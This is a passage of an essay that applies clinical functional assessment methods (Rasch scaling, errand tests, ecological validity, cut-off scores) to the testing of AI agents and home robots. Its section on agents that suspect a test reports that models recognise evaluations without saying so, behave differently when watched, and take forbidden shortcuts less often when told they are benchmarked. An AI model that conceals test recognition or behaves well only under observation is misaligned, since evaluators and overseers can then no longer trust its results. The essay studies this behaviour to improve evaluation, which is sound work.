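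A Rasch model would not reveal some faults. Bulut examined one set of results with a reported success rate of 69.6%, but its detailed file recorded all 500 tasks as failures. A Rasch model would treat that file as the record of a perfectly consistent, very weak agent. Bulut found the fault by comparing the file with the reported rate.

How to handle misfit is more contentious. According to Winsteps, Rasch analysts treat the model as the standard and regard results that don't fit it as distorted, even if they contain important information. Test developers therefore often remove misfitting items. Fischl and Fisher removed three skills from their computer test, two of which concerned putting the physical and virtual workspace back in order after the task.

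That may be reasonable for building a clean scale of ability, but an AI tester following the same rule might drop the step of turning off the hob. Able robots could be just as likely as weak ones to leave it on, so the step would be a poor measure of ability but still essential for measuring safety. Testers should publish the results for misfitting steps even if they leave those steps out of the scale.

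### Graders with different standards

Researchers have also begun estimating the severity of language models used as raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied many-facet Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech. The language models differed systematically from people in severity and in how they used the rating scale, and question order also affected their answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a similar formula for ratings of written summaries, with one term for the rater's severity and another for the quality being rated. Testers could use the same method for language models that grade agents' trajectories.

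Many agent tests have too few graders to separate a grader's strictness (C) from the difficulty of the tasks. Caban (2026) found in *Measurement Without Validity* that three of four widely used agent benchmarks score every attempt with a single fixed rule, so they have only one grader. If that rule is too strict, the tasks look harder than they are.

The effect can be large. In Zheng and Hsu's test of graders, described earlier, a program that took the last number in the output as the answer would have reported a 12% success rate for an agent that a person scored at 47%, making the agent look almost 2 logits weaker than it was.

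A correction of that size would fix that agent's average, but it might be wrong for another agent. The program marked correct answers wrong when the last number in the output wasn't the answer, so an agent that always ended with its answer would lose no points this way. A tester should have at least two graders score the same recorded attempts by several agents. If the gap between the graders is about the same for every agent, a single severity value will correct it. If the gap varies, the tester needs to fix the grader.

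## Repeating the test, and the effect of being observed

A Rasch scale can correct for a harsh grader or a difficult kitchen, but not for a person who remembers the test from last month or takes more care because a therapist is watching. Testers of AI agents face problems similar to both.

### Tests that lose their novelty

Someone who takes the EFPT a second time may remember that one medicine bottle has another person's name on it and that the account can't cover both bills. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab therefore advises giving the test only once per patient, which seriously limits its use for checking whether treatment has worked.

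Clinicians who do compare two scores often use the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference that is unlikely to be random error. AbilityLab gives this as 5.3 points on the EFPT for people with acute schizophrenia and 3.7 for people with chronic schizophrenia. Both figures look too small, because scores in the two groups varied so widely (standard deviations of 20.4 and 17.3) that they imply a reliability of about 0.99, while agreement between the test's raters was only 0.91 in the stroke study. Even an accurate figure would not account for practice, which tends to shift everyone's score in the same direction.

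The usual remedy is a parallel version, a second set of tasks with different content but the same difficulty. Matching the difficulty isn't easy. In a 2008 study that AbilityLab cites, 35 healthy adults averaged 1.7 points for cooking oatmeal and 2.6 for a casserole, with higher scores meaning they needed more help. A patient who cooked oatmeal before treatment and a casserole afterwards could seem to have got slightly worse without having changed.

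Examiners can create many versions of the MET by writing new errands for each building. But Shirley Ryan AbilityLab notes that this tailoring makes the test's reliability hard to establish. It also cites evidence that people failed fewer errands after training in managing goals. Before crediting the training, researchers need to know how much people improve just from taking the test a second time.

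Practice should affect AMPS results less because people already know the tasks well, and the scale lets the therapist use different tasks the second time. Moon, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Occupation-Based Community Rehabilitation for Improving Activities of Daily Living*, changed the tasks in this way for three people living at home after a stroke. One of them fetched a drink from the refrigerator and made a bed before the programme, then got dressed and made instant noodles after it. All three people's process measures rose, by 0.8 to 1.3 logits, more than the 0.5 that Moon and colleagues treat as statistically significant.

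They also cite the test's retest reliability, which shows how consistently it ranks people on two occasions (1 is perfect).

| Tasks observed | Motor skills | Process skills |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Two or more | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The improvement is close to what the standard formula predicts from combining two equally reliable tasks (0.90 and 0.83). These figures don't rule out a practice effect, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone improved by the same amount.

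### How much healthy people vary

Healthy people's results also vary from person to person, which makes a single score harder to interpret. In the stroke study, the healthy adults' EFPT scores had a standard deviation of 2.3, larger than their average, so a few needed much more help than the rest. On the big-store version of the MET, the slowest healthy adult took almost three times as long as the fastest.

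The same person's performance also varies from one occasion to the next. In *Measuring within-day cognitive performance using the experience sampling method*, healthy adults repeatedly took a 30-second test of mental speed during their ordinary days. They got slightly faster in the first half of the study and then levelled off, so a few practice rounds before the first real test might remove much of the practice effect. They were faster later in the day and tended to make more mistakes when they were in a bad mood.

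However, mood doesn't seem to be the main cause of such variation. In *Exploring the relationship between mean performance and within-person variability*, 375 adults took eight smartphone tests five times each over ten days. A person's average score was the strongest predictor of how much their results varied, ahead of mood and demographic factors. People with better averages varied less on tests of memory and executive functions but more on tests of working memory, possibly because the working memory tests were hard even for able people.

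Both studies used short tests on healthy or mostly healthy people, and mood, tiredness and luck have more chances to affect the result of an hour of errands. The studies still suggest that a therapist should be more cautious about one poor result than one good result, because a person who does badly on average often has more variable results.

### Average success and success every time

AI agents don't get tired, but many choose their actions partly at random, and small differences in a scene can change what they do. Testers can measure this variation far better than therapists can measure a person's. A tester can run many copies of an agent, each with no memory of the others' attempts, so no copy gains from practice.

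The results support two measures, the average success rate and the chance that the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, which τ-bench reports as pass^k. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*ᵏ. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵).

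Two hypothetical tea-making robots show why testers need both measures. Robot A has an 80% chance of success in every kitchen. Robot B always succeeds in four kitchens out of five and always fails in the fifth.

| | Average success | Five successes in a row in a random kitchen | At least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |
| **Robot B** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

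Robot A will eventually fail for every owner. Robot B always works for most owners and never works for the rest, who could find this out by trying it on the first day. A tester who ran each robot once in each of 100 kitchens could not tell them apart, but running each robot five times in each of 20 kitchens would reveal the difference with the same number of attempts.

The last column instead counts a task as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. That is reasonable for a programmer who can discard four bad drafts, but not for a robot that may start a fire on the first attempt.

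Even 500 attempts by copies of one model show only how much that model's performance varies, not how other models would perform. If the developer updates the model between two rounds of testing, the second round tests a different model under the same name.

Starting every copy without memories of earlier attempts is the right way to predict how a robot will do on its first day in a new home. Most owners will also want to know how it does after a month, when it has learned where the sugar is kept. Testers can let one copy keep its memory, reset another before each attempt, and compare their results. The difference is the practice effect, which a therapist can't measure in a single patient.

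### Practice through training data

A test's tasks can leak even if each copy of an AI agent forgets its earlier attempts. If somebody publishes the tasks or their solutions, a developer may include them in the next model's training data, deliberately or not. A leaked task can then lose its novelty for every later model trained on it, whereas a patient who learns the EFPT's tricks spoils the test only for that patient.

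The AI equivalent of a parallel version is a set of private or newly written tasks. These need the same difficulty check as the oatmeal and casserole tasks. A lower score on hidden tasks doesn't prove that an agent had memorised the public ones, because something else may have changed, as with the smaller coordinating model in A²-MEAS.

A fairer check would use two agents, one trained before the public tasks appeared and one trained after. If the older agent does equally well on the public and private tasks but the newer one does much better on the public ones, a leak is the most likely explanation. Testers would also have to replace private tasks from time to time, because running them on a developer's servers may reveal them to the developer.

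### What people can do and what they do

The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* separates capacity from performance. Capacity is what a person can do in a standard environment, which usually means a test. Performance is what the person does in their own surroundings, with whatever help and obstacles are there. The experiments with familiar and unfamiliar kitchens showed that frail people often organise a task better at home. Performance can also fall below capacity when a person has an ability but doesn't use it.

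Nieto, Lujan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerometry and the Capacity–Performance Gap*, studied four people who had lost some use of one arm after a stroke. Each person did similar everyday tasks, such as laundry, making a sandwich and sorting medicines, in a simulated apartment and at home, five or six days apart. The researchers told them to do the tasks naturally and did not say which hand to use. A camera on the person's chest filmed both arms, and two assistants marked in every frame whether each hand was doing something useful.

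This table shows useful activity in the impaired hand as a share of useful activity in the other hand. The arm test has a maximum score of 56.

| Score on the arm test | Laboratory | Home |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 56 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The problem is clearest in the person with a moderate impairment, whose weaker hand did almost two-thirds as much as the stronger one in the laboratory but only about a sixth as much at home. A therapist who saw only the laboratory session would have greatly overestimated how much this person used the hand at home.

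Four people are too few to show how common such gaps are. Being filmed doesn't easily explain the gap, because both sessions were filmed. But the home session was also a scripted task on camera, so it didn't fully capture ordinary life, and nobody knows how much these people used the hand when no one was recording.

An agent can have a similar gap. The invented tea robot may turn off the hob reliably when its reasoning covers safety but not when it is looking for sugar. Its developer needs to know whether the robot can't turn a stiff knob or can but often doesn't, because the first problem calls for better hands and the second for different training.

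### Agents that suspect a test

A patient always knows when a therapist is testing them, but an agent has to work it out, and recent models often consider the possibility. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026). This Chinese news report covers *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some Chinese models can also recognise safety tests.

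Considering whether something is a test is different from recognising one. If a model also wondered about this in 96% of its ordinary work, its suspicion would not indicate whether it was being tested. Testers therefore also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use, just as they need to know a grader's false alarm rate.

Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested can also miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

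Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by examining the model's internal activity. According to its documentation for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed each transcript of an automated safety audit, and a judge scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the documentation gives little idea of whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

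### How recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments suggest that an agent behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, so tests of that model would make it look safer than it is.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured improved their results substantially if the description was correct and lowered them if it was wrong.

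So an agent's guess about what testers want may matter more than whether it recognises the test. The invented tea robot might hurry and forget the hob if it guessed the observer was timing it, but check the hob twice if it guessed the test was about safety.

A small outside experiment fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempted agents to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the line and 53% with it). The line revealed both that there was a test and roughly what it measured, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. These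 results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Testers could check whether an agent's beliefs about the test affect its behavior by giving copies of the agent the same kitchen with different introductions. One group would get only the request for tea, and others would also be told that this was a test, a test of speed, or a test of safety. If every group leaves the hob on equally often, those beliefs probably have little effect on that error. If the rates differ, testers should publish the rate for each group.

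Until testers have such results, they should treat good behaviour in a recognised test as evidence of capacity, because it shows that the agent can act safely, but as weaker evidence of performance. Bad behaviour is still evidence, even if the agent believed that nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating it as important evidence, partly because models gave invalid reasons for believing that the people they could harm were simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, however, that bad behaviour may be more common in a test than in real use.

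### Watching ordinary use

The most direct way to measure performance is to observe work that nobody set up as a test. AI companies already do some of this with software agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, simulations of real use, and monitoring of the company's own use of its models.

A home robot could record what it does every day. Suppose 100 households each have a robot like the invented one, which makes three cups of tea a day and leaves the hob on once every hundred cups. In 30 days, the robots would make 9,000 cups and leave the hob on about 90 times. XDOF's laboratory could run that many attempts in about 19 days, but not in 100 lived-in kitchens with children, visitors and tea towels. If the robots record all the time, they also can't use the recording to tell when they are being tested.

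The record would need to show who turned off the hob, because people at home will often do it without saying so. Owners who distrust the robot may also give it only easy jobs, and its success rate would then overstate its ability.

During ordinary use in somebody's home, a robot's camera can also record medicines, arguments, visitors and children. The owner can agree to this, but not on behalf of every guest. Even a log of when the hob was on can show when people get up and when they are away.

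Nieto and colleagues wanted to avoid the same problem, since filming patients at home is intrusive and often impractical. They fitted patients with watches that record movement, used the laboratory video to train software to recognise useful hand movements, and tested whether it could recognise them at home from the watch data alone. It classified 80% and 87% of the home data correctly for the two mildly impaired people, but only 62% for the moderately impaired person, who had the largest gap between laboratory and home. Its 98% for the most impaired person shows little, because that person made no useful movements with the hand at home, so software that labelled everything "not useful" would have done as well.

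A sensor on the hob could do a similar job for the robot. It would record how long a burner stayed lit with nothing on it and whether the robot or a person turned it off, without filming anyone. It wouldn't show why the robot left the burner on. For that, the robot could store only the last few minutes of video in its own memory and, only after a lapse, ask the household's permission to send a clip. Testers would still need some volunteers willing to share complete recordings for a few days, to find lapses that the sensor missed.

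## Whether the score predicts performance in real life

Sensors in people's homes can show how often a robot leaves the hob on, but only after people have bought it. A test has to provide useful evidence before then, just as a therapist has to judge, before a patient leaves hospital, whether she will manage alone.

Psychologists say that a test has ecological validity if its scores predict how people function in the real world. Some also use the term for a test that merely resembles real life. The invented tea test resembles real life closely because the robot uses a real kettle on a real hob, but that doesn't show that robots with good scores will be safe in their owners' homes. A test can also predict real-life performance without resembling real life. If the robots that stacked blocks carelessly were also the ones that left hobs on, stacking blocks would be a good safety test for a kitchen.

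### The argument for starting from real life

Paul Burgess and colleagues argued in 2006 that psychologists should build tests of executive functions from real-world activities. They criticised the profession's reliance on older tests such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, and changes the rule without warning. Tests like this came from laboratory research and theories that psychologists have since largely abandoned, and clinicians adopted them later.

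Some researchers begin with an assumed mental ability, such as flexibility, and look for a task that measures it. Burgess and colleagues proposed beginning with something people have to do, such as shopping, studying how it goes wrong, and then reproducing the demands of that activity under controlled conditions. Their main example was the Multiple Errands Test (MET).

This is a good argument about where to look for test tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores will predict how a person does at home, which also depends on habits, relatives and what they choose to attempt. Burgess and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 1998, when they called tests that formalise a real activity "inherently ecologically valid", which would mean that nobody needs to check whether the scores predict performance in real life.

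### What researchers accept as proof

Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualization of the term “ecological validity” in neuropsychological research*, examined how researchers use the term for lifelike tests of executive functions. Their search found 514 articles, of which 90 met their criteria. Only 28 of the 90 defined ecological validity:

- 14 required both prediction and resemblance
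- 10 required only prediction
- four required only resemblance.

Another 30 articles gave no definition but drew a conclusion about ecological validity from their results. Of these, 18 relied on prediction alone, five on both prediction and resemblance, and the rest on other evidence. Across all 90 articles, about a third used the term for prediction, a third used it for both prediction and resemblance, and a third were unclear or used it for something else.

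Defining ecological validity didn't always affect whether a study claimed it. One 2009 study defined it partly as prediction, and still called its test ecologically valid after finding no link between the test and two measures of daily functioning.

The same group's second review, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), covered 32 articles that claimed to have demonstrated ecological validity. Only 19 based the claim on predicting how people function. The other 13 relied on evidence such as participants' opinions, correlations with other tests, or differences between groups. A difference between groups is weak evidence for this purpose, because a therapist already knows that her patient has had a stroke and needs to know whether this patient will cope better than another stroke patient.

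Most of the 19 predictive studies had small samples and measured daily functioning with rating scales instead of observing it. Most also did not correct for multiple comparisons. For example, a researcher who compares the MET's four error counts with five outcomes makes 20 comparisons and, at the usual threshold, can expect one to look significant by chance. The review found that scientific rigour was especially poor in studies of "naturalistic" tests, which look the most convincing.

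### What the NAT and the MET predict

Studies that followed patients after they left hospital provide some evidence for both the NAT and the MET. Schwartz and colleagues compared NAT scores at discharge with scores on a standard scale of independence in household and community tasks six months later. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab reports a similar study of the hospital version of the MET, in which Maier and colleagues measured how much patients took part in everyday life and society.

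| | NAT | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Patients followed | 48 | 30 |
| Time after discharge | Six months | 180 days |
| Correlation with later functioning | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Plausible range for the correlation | 0.35 to 0.74 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 16% |
| Pairs of patients in the right order | About 70% | About 63% |

The last row shows how often, of two patients, the one with the better test score would also have the better outcome, if scores and outcomes are normally distributed. Both tests do better than guessing, which would be right half the time, but neither is good enough to be the only basis for deciding whether someone can go home. The ranges overlap too much to show that the NAT predicts better than the MET.

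The NAT predicted later independence better than any of the attention tests the patients took, and better than the thinking and communication part of the Functional Independence Measure, on which hospital staff rate how much help a patient needs. NAT scores were still linked to later independence after the researchers allowed for age, attention and those staff ratings. This is the strongest evidence here for Burgess's approach, because watching people make toast gave information about later independence that the desk tests had missed.

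Schwartz and colleagues repeated the NAT at the six-month follow-up. The new scores correlated 0.64 with independence at that time, only slightly more than the 0.58 for the discharge scores. Changes in the patients over those six months therefore explain little of the variation in independence that the discharge scores didn't predict. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between a test table and a home, or from errors in the independence scale. Only 48 of the 100 patients in the original study were followed up, and the others may have fared differently.

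Shirley Ryan AbilityLab cites a much stronger correlation for the MET, −0.76 with independence in everyday tasks (negative because more errors go with less independence). But that study had only nine participants and didn't test whether scores predicted later independence. AbilityLab lists the result under "face validity", the technical term for resemblance, so the confusion that Suchy and colleagues found in research articles also appears in a guide for clinicians.

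### Cut-off scores on the AMPS

A therapist usually has to make a yes-or-no decision, so the AMPS has cut-off scores. Merritt and colleagues tested them on the records of 137 people with HIV. They counted people who scored below 1.5 logits on the motor scale as needing help in the community, and separately did the same for people who scored below 1.0 logits on the process scale.

| Cut-off | Independent people classed correctly | People needing help classed correctly |
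|---|---|---|
| Motor, 1.5 logits | 78% | 74% |
| Process, 1.0 logit | 79% | 75% |
| Both scales, where they agreed | 82% | 90% |

The two scales agreed for only 88 of the 137 people, so the more accurate combined rule left more than a third of them unclassified. Only 18 people in the sample were independent, so the true value of the 78% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%.

These results also aren't predictions in the full sense, because Merritt and colleagues compared the scores with the opinion of the therapist who had carried out the assessment, not with what happened later. A therapist who has just watched someone struggle to make an omelette is likely to judge that the person needs help, so some agreement was almost inevitable.

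Other sources give 2.0 logits as the motor cut-off because they use it for a different purpose. People who score below 2.0 tend to show noticeable effort or clumsiness, though they may still manage alone. The 1.5 cut-off is for deciding whether someone is likely to need help in the community. A score of 1.7 is therefore below the cut-off for effort or clumsiness but above the one for needing help.

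The averages and spreads that Merritt and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of the effect of using the wrong cut-off. If scores in each group are normally distributed, the 2.0 cut-off would identify about 88% of the people who needed help, up from 74%, but would correctly class only about 60% of the independent people, down from 78%. A higher cut-off is reasonable if missing someone who needs help is much worse than offering unnecessary help.

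### How many people a good test misjudges

Even with an accuracy of 75 to 80%, how far a result can be trusted for one person depends, as with a grader's alarms, on what share of the group needs help. In the HIV sample, 87% did. Suppose a therapist applies the process cut-off, with the same accuracy, to 1,000 people of whom only 100 need help.

| | HIV sample | Invented group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
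| People who need help | 119 | 100 |
| Classed as needing help | 93 | 264 |
| Of these, really need help | 89 (96%) | 75 (28%) |
| Classed as independent | 44 | 736 |
| Of these, really independent | 14 (32%) | 711 (97%) |

In the invented group, the test would wrongly flag 189 people as needing help and miss 25 of the 100 who do need it. A therapist who declared everyone independent without testing them would be right about 90% of the group, compared with 79% for the test, but her judgment would be useless because she would miss all 100 people who need help. The HIV sample has the opposite problem, since about two-thirds of the people the test cleared needed help.

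The same arithmetic applies to approving robots. If ten of 100 home robots were unsafe, a test this accurate would reject about 19 safe ones and approve two or three unsafe ones. Manufacturers whose robots failed would have good reason to demand a second, longer test, and regulators would have just as much reason to keep monitoring the robots that passed.

### Whether agents' scores carry over to new tests

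Developers of agent benchmarks rarely publish a figure like the NAT's 0.58 to show how well scores predict performance in real life. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should, and proposes judging agents by how well their rankings carry over to unfamiliar tasks instead of by their average scores on familiar ones.

Their main evidence comes from a competition with 149 teams, whose agents had to plan or carry out maintenance work on industrial equipment. Teams could see their scores on a public test, and the organisers later ran a hidden one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the teams in the same order.

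| Part of the competition | Teams compared | Rank correlation | Average change on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 | Down 11.3 points |
| Carrying out the work | 13 | −0.13 | Not given |

The planning result is fairly encouraging for choosing between agents, but not for predicting how well they will do. A buyer who chose the planning agent with the top score would probably have got one of the better ones, but it would have done worse than its score suggested. The second result looks alarming, but Patel and colleagues rightly call it only suggestive, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

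Close competition may also have lowered these correlations. In the planning part, 20 teams had only eight different public scores among them. When agents are nearly equal, small chance differences can change their ranking, even if the test would easily separate a good agent from a terrible one.

Patel and colleagues suggest three checks, from mild to severe. Testers can hold back some tasks of the same kind, rank agents on one kind of equipment and test them on another, or reword the tasks without changing what they require. In one benchmark they discuss, the pass rate was 84.1% for tasks about bearings but 42.7% for tasks about motors. It also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests used the vaguer language of machine operators.

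They also sketch a formula that starts with an agent's average score and subtracts penalties for an unstable rank and uneven results. They haven't yet set the size of the penalties or tested the formula. They do list results that would count against their argument. For example, they would consider their worry unfounded if rankings on familiar and unfamiliar tasks generally correlated at 0.85 or more.

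Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to what happens in real use, such as how often operators override an agent. Their hidden test would show whether a robot that makes tea well in one test kitchen also does so in another, but not whether the robot is safe in a home where the telephone rings and a child wants juice.

### Errors that build up on the way to a score

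In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban argues that benchmark scores lose meaning in three stages: writing the tasks, simulating the people or surroundings, and judging the results. If the stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid information, 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a proved result.

Multiplying the percentages works only if the stages fail independently. If each percentage is the share of attempts that a stage handles properly, 70% of attempts survive when the same ones go wrong at every stage, but only 25% survive when no attempt goes wrong twice. Errors can also cancel out in an average. The 42% is therefore best read as a warning that three modest problems can add up to a large one.

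The evidence on simulated people is more direct. Caban describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that used the shop tasks from τ-bench to compare simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

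Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations also predicted results less accurately for the first group. A company could therefore choose an agent with a good average score and still give some of its customers worse service than the test suggested.

These were real people, but they were doing set tasks. The OpenAI comparison described earlier went further by including real use, where all six models did better than in safety tests. If the gap were the same size for all six, it would matter little for choosing a model, but it would matter a great deal for estimating how often any of them misbehaves.

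For robots, the equivalent question is whether scores in simulation predict scores in the real world. A 2024 study compared robot-control models' scores in SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments, with the same models' scores on real robots. The two correlated strongly after the simulated scenes and robot movements had been made to match the real ones more closely. This is encouraging for picking things up and opening drawers, but a simulator that reproduces a drawer well may not reproduce boiling water or an interruption.

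The question is becoming more pressing because developers increasingly want agents to learn in simulation before they enter people's homes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent in increasingly realistic virtual environments until it can work in the real world without earlier experience there. At each stage, somebody has to decide whether the agent is ready to move on, and that decision will be little better than a guess if simulated scores don't predict real failures.

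### Giving agents psychologists' laboratory tests

Some AI researchers have given language models the kind of laboratory test that Burgess and colleagues criticised. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts three such tests into a set called NeuroCognition. In one, the model completes a pattern. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. The third is the card-sorting test.

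Across ten models, the average NeuroCognition score correlated 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, two of which, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, test agents. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.50 and 0.97. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence about these tests in particular. Haznitrama and colleagues also analysed ten of the 11 benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single general factor explained 75% of the variation. This suggests that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, in which case almost any sensible test will correlate with the rest.

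A better check is whether a laboratory test predicts the specific ability it is meant to measure. Scores on a hard version of card sorting had a correlation of only 0.24 with scores on a test of how well models cope with a change of task, which could easily be due to chance. Scores on the picture patterns had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on a set of visual puzzles, but only six models had results for both.

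The same score can also have different causes in people and models. In the box test, people lost points mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see their past moves. The models always had that record and still made errors. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 0.63 out of 1 on a hard version that used only pictures and 0.99 when it also got the information as text. A psychologist who interpreted the lower score as if it were a person's would conclude that GPT-5 had a poor memory, when it actually had trouble working from the pictures.

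Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted the idea behind card sorting to a task closer to an agent's ordinary work. Four agents arranged meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning. Ye measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplied these shares to get an adaptation score. The results here are from runs in which the second change was to a group that had never worked before.

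| Model | Score for adapting | Tasks completed after the second change |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 0.38 | 66% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 0.15 | 39% |
| gpt-5.5 | 0.14 | 87% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 0.06 | 60% |

GPT-5.5 had one of the lower scores for adapting but completed by far the most tasks. It usually called the working tools along with some broken ones. An agent that makes half its calls to working tools after each of two changes scores only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5), even if it completes every task. Ye points out that the extra calls take time but also protect against failure. GPT-5.5 was already able to adapt, since its average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 when Ye told it to stay with the tool that had worked most recently and switch after a failure.

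Neither study compares its scores with agents' performance in real use, so neither shows that laboratory tests predict it. Such tests are more useful for investigating a failure someone has already found. If the invented tea robot kept returning to an empty sugar jar, a test like Ye's could show whether it had trouble changing its approach in general or only in that kitchen.

### A study that would test the clinical approach

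The evidence so far doesn't show whether scoring agents the way therapists score people would predict their real failures better than a plain success rate. Researchers could test this by scoring the same test attempts both ways and then tracking the agents' failures in real use.

Suppose 12 kinds of home robot go to 40 homes each, 480 robots in all. Each robot first makes 20 cups of tea in its new kitchen while a camera films it. One team records only whether each attempt produced good tea. Another team, working separately, scores the help the robot needed, its errors, and its safety. Each robot then makes three cups a day for 60 days, or 86,400 cups across all the robots.

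A device on each hob turns off any burner that has been lit for a minute with nothing on it, and counts how often this happens. The count is an observed outcome rather than a rating, which would avoid the main weakness of the clinical research. The device also protects the households, so the researchers can keep robots that did badly in the test in the study. Removing them would lose the cases that best show whether the test works. Clinical studies have a similar problem, because patients with poor scores may get more help at home and then do better than the test predicted.

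The researchers would have to settle several other things before they begin:

- **The main outcome.** They should choose one, such as the number of automatic shut-offs per 100 cups, so that they can't search through many results for a favourable one.
- **Who knows the scores.** The owners shouldn't know them, because someone who has heard that a robot is unsafe will watch it more closely.
- **The cost of scoring.** If a full clinical record takes as long as running and checking two more attempts, the success rate should get three times as many attempts. Otherwise, the clinical method could win simply because people spent more time on it.
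- **The comparison.** They should work out how to combine the scores using eight kinds of robot, then predict the results of the other four. Homes with the same robot are too similar to count as independent evidence.

The clinical record's likely advantage is that it counts minor errors, which can show up in a short trial when serious ones don't. The study should test directly whether this improves prediction. If a robot leaves the hob on once in every hundred cups, there is only an 18% chance that this will happen in 20 attempts, so both teams will usually miss it. If the same robot turns the hob off late once in every ten cups, there is an 88% chance of seeing that at least once. A PASS-style safety score records a late turn-off, while a success rate ignores it. The clinical method should therefore predict better if robots that are often late are also the ones that sometimes forget completely.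 If lateness and forgetting have different causes, the extra scoring may add nothing.

The result should be easy for a buyer to understand. Suppose 96 of the 480 homes have three or more shut-offs, and each team may name in advance the 96 homes it considers most likely to be among them. Naming homes at random would find about 19. If the team using the success rate found 30 and the team using the clinical record found 55, the extra work would clearly be worthwhile. If they found 30 and 33, most testers would do better to spend the money on more attempts.

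A company could try a cheaper version first with customer-service agents. It would score 30 combinations of model and software on a test, then randomly assign real requests among them, so that some didn't get easier customers, and count how often a person had to correct each one's results. If the study found a correlation of 0.58 between the clinical score and real failures, the same as the NAT had with later independence, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.28 to 0.78. The company would probably have to repeat the study with its next generation of agents to tell which kind of score predicted better.
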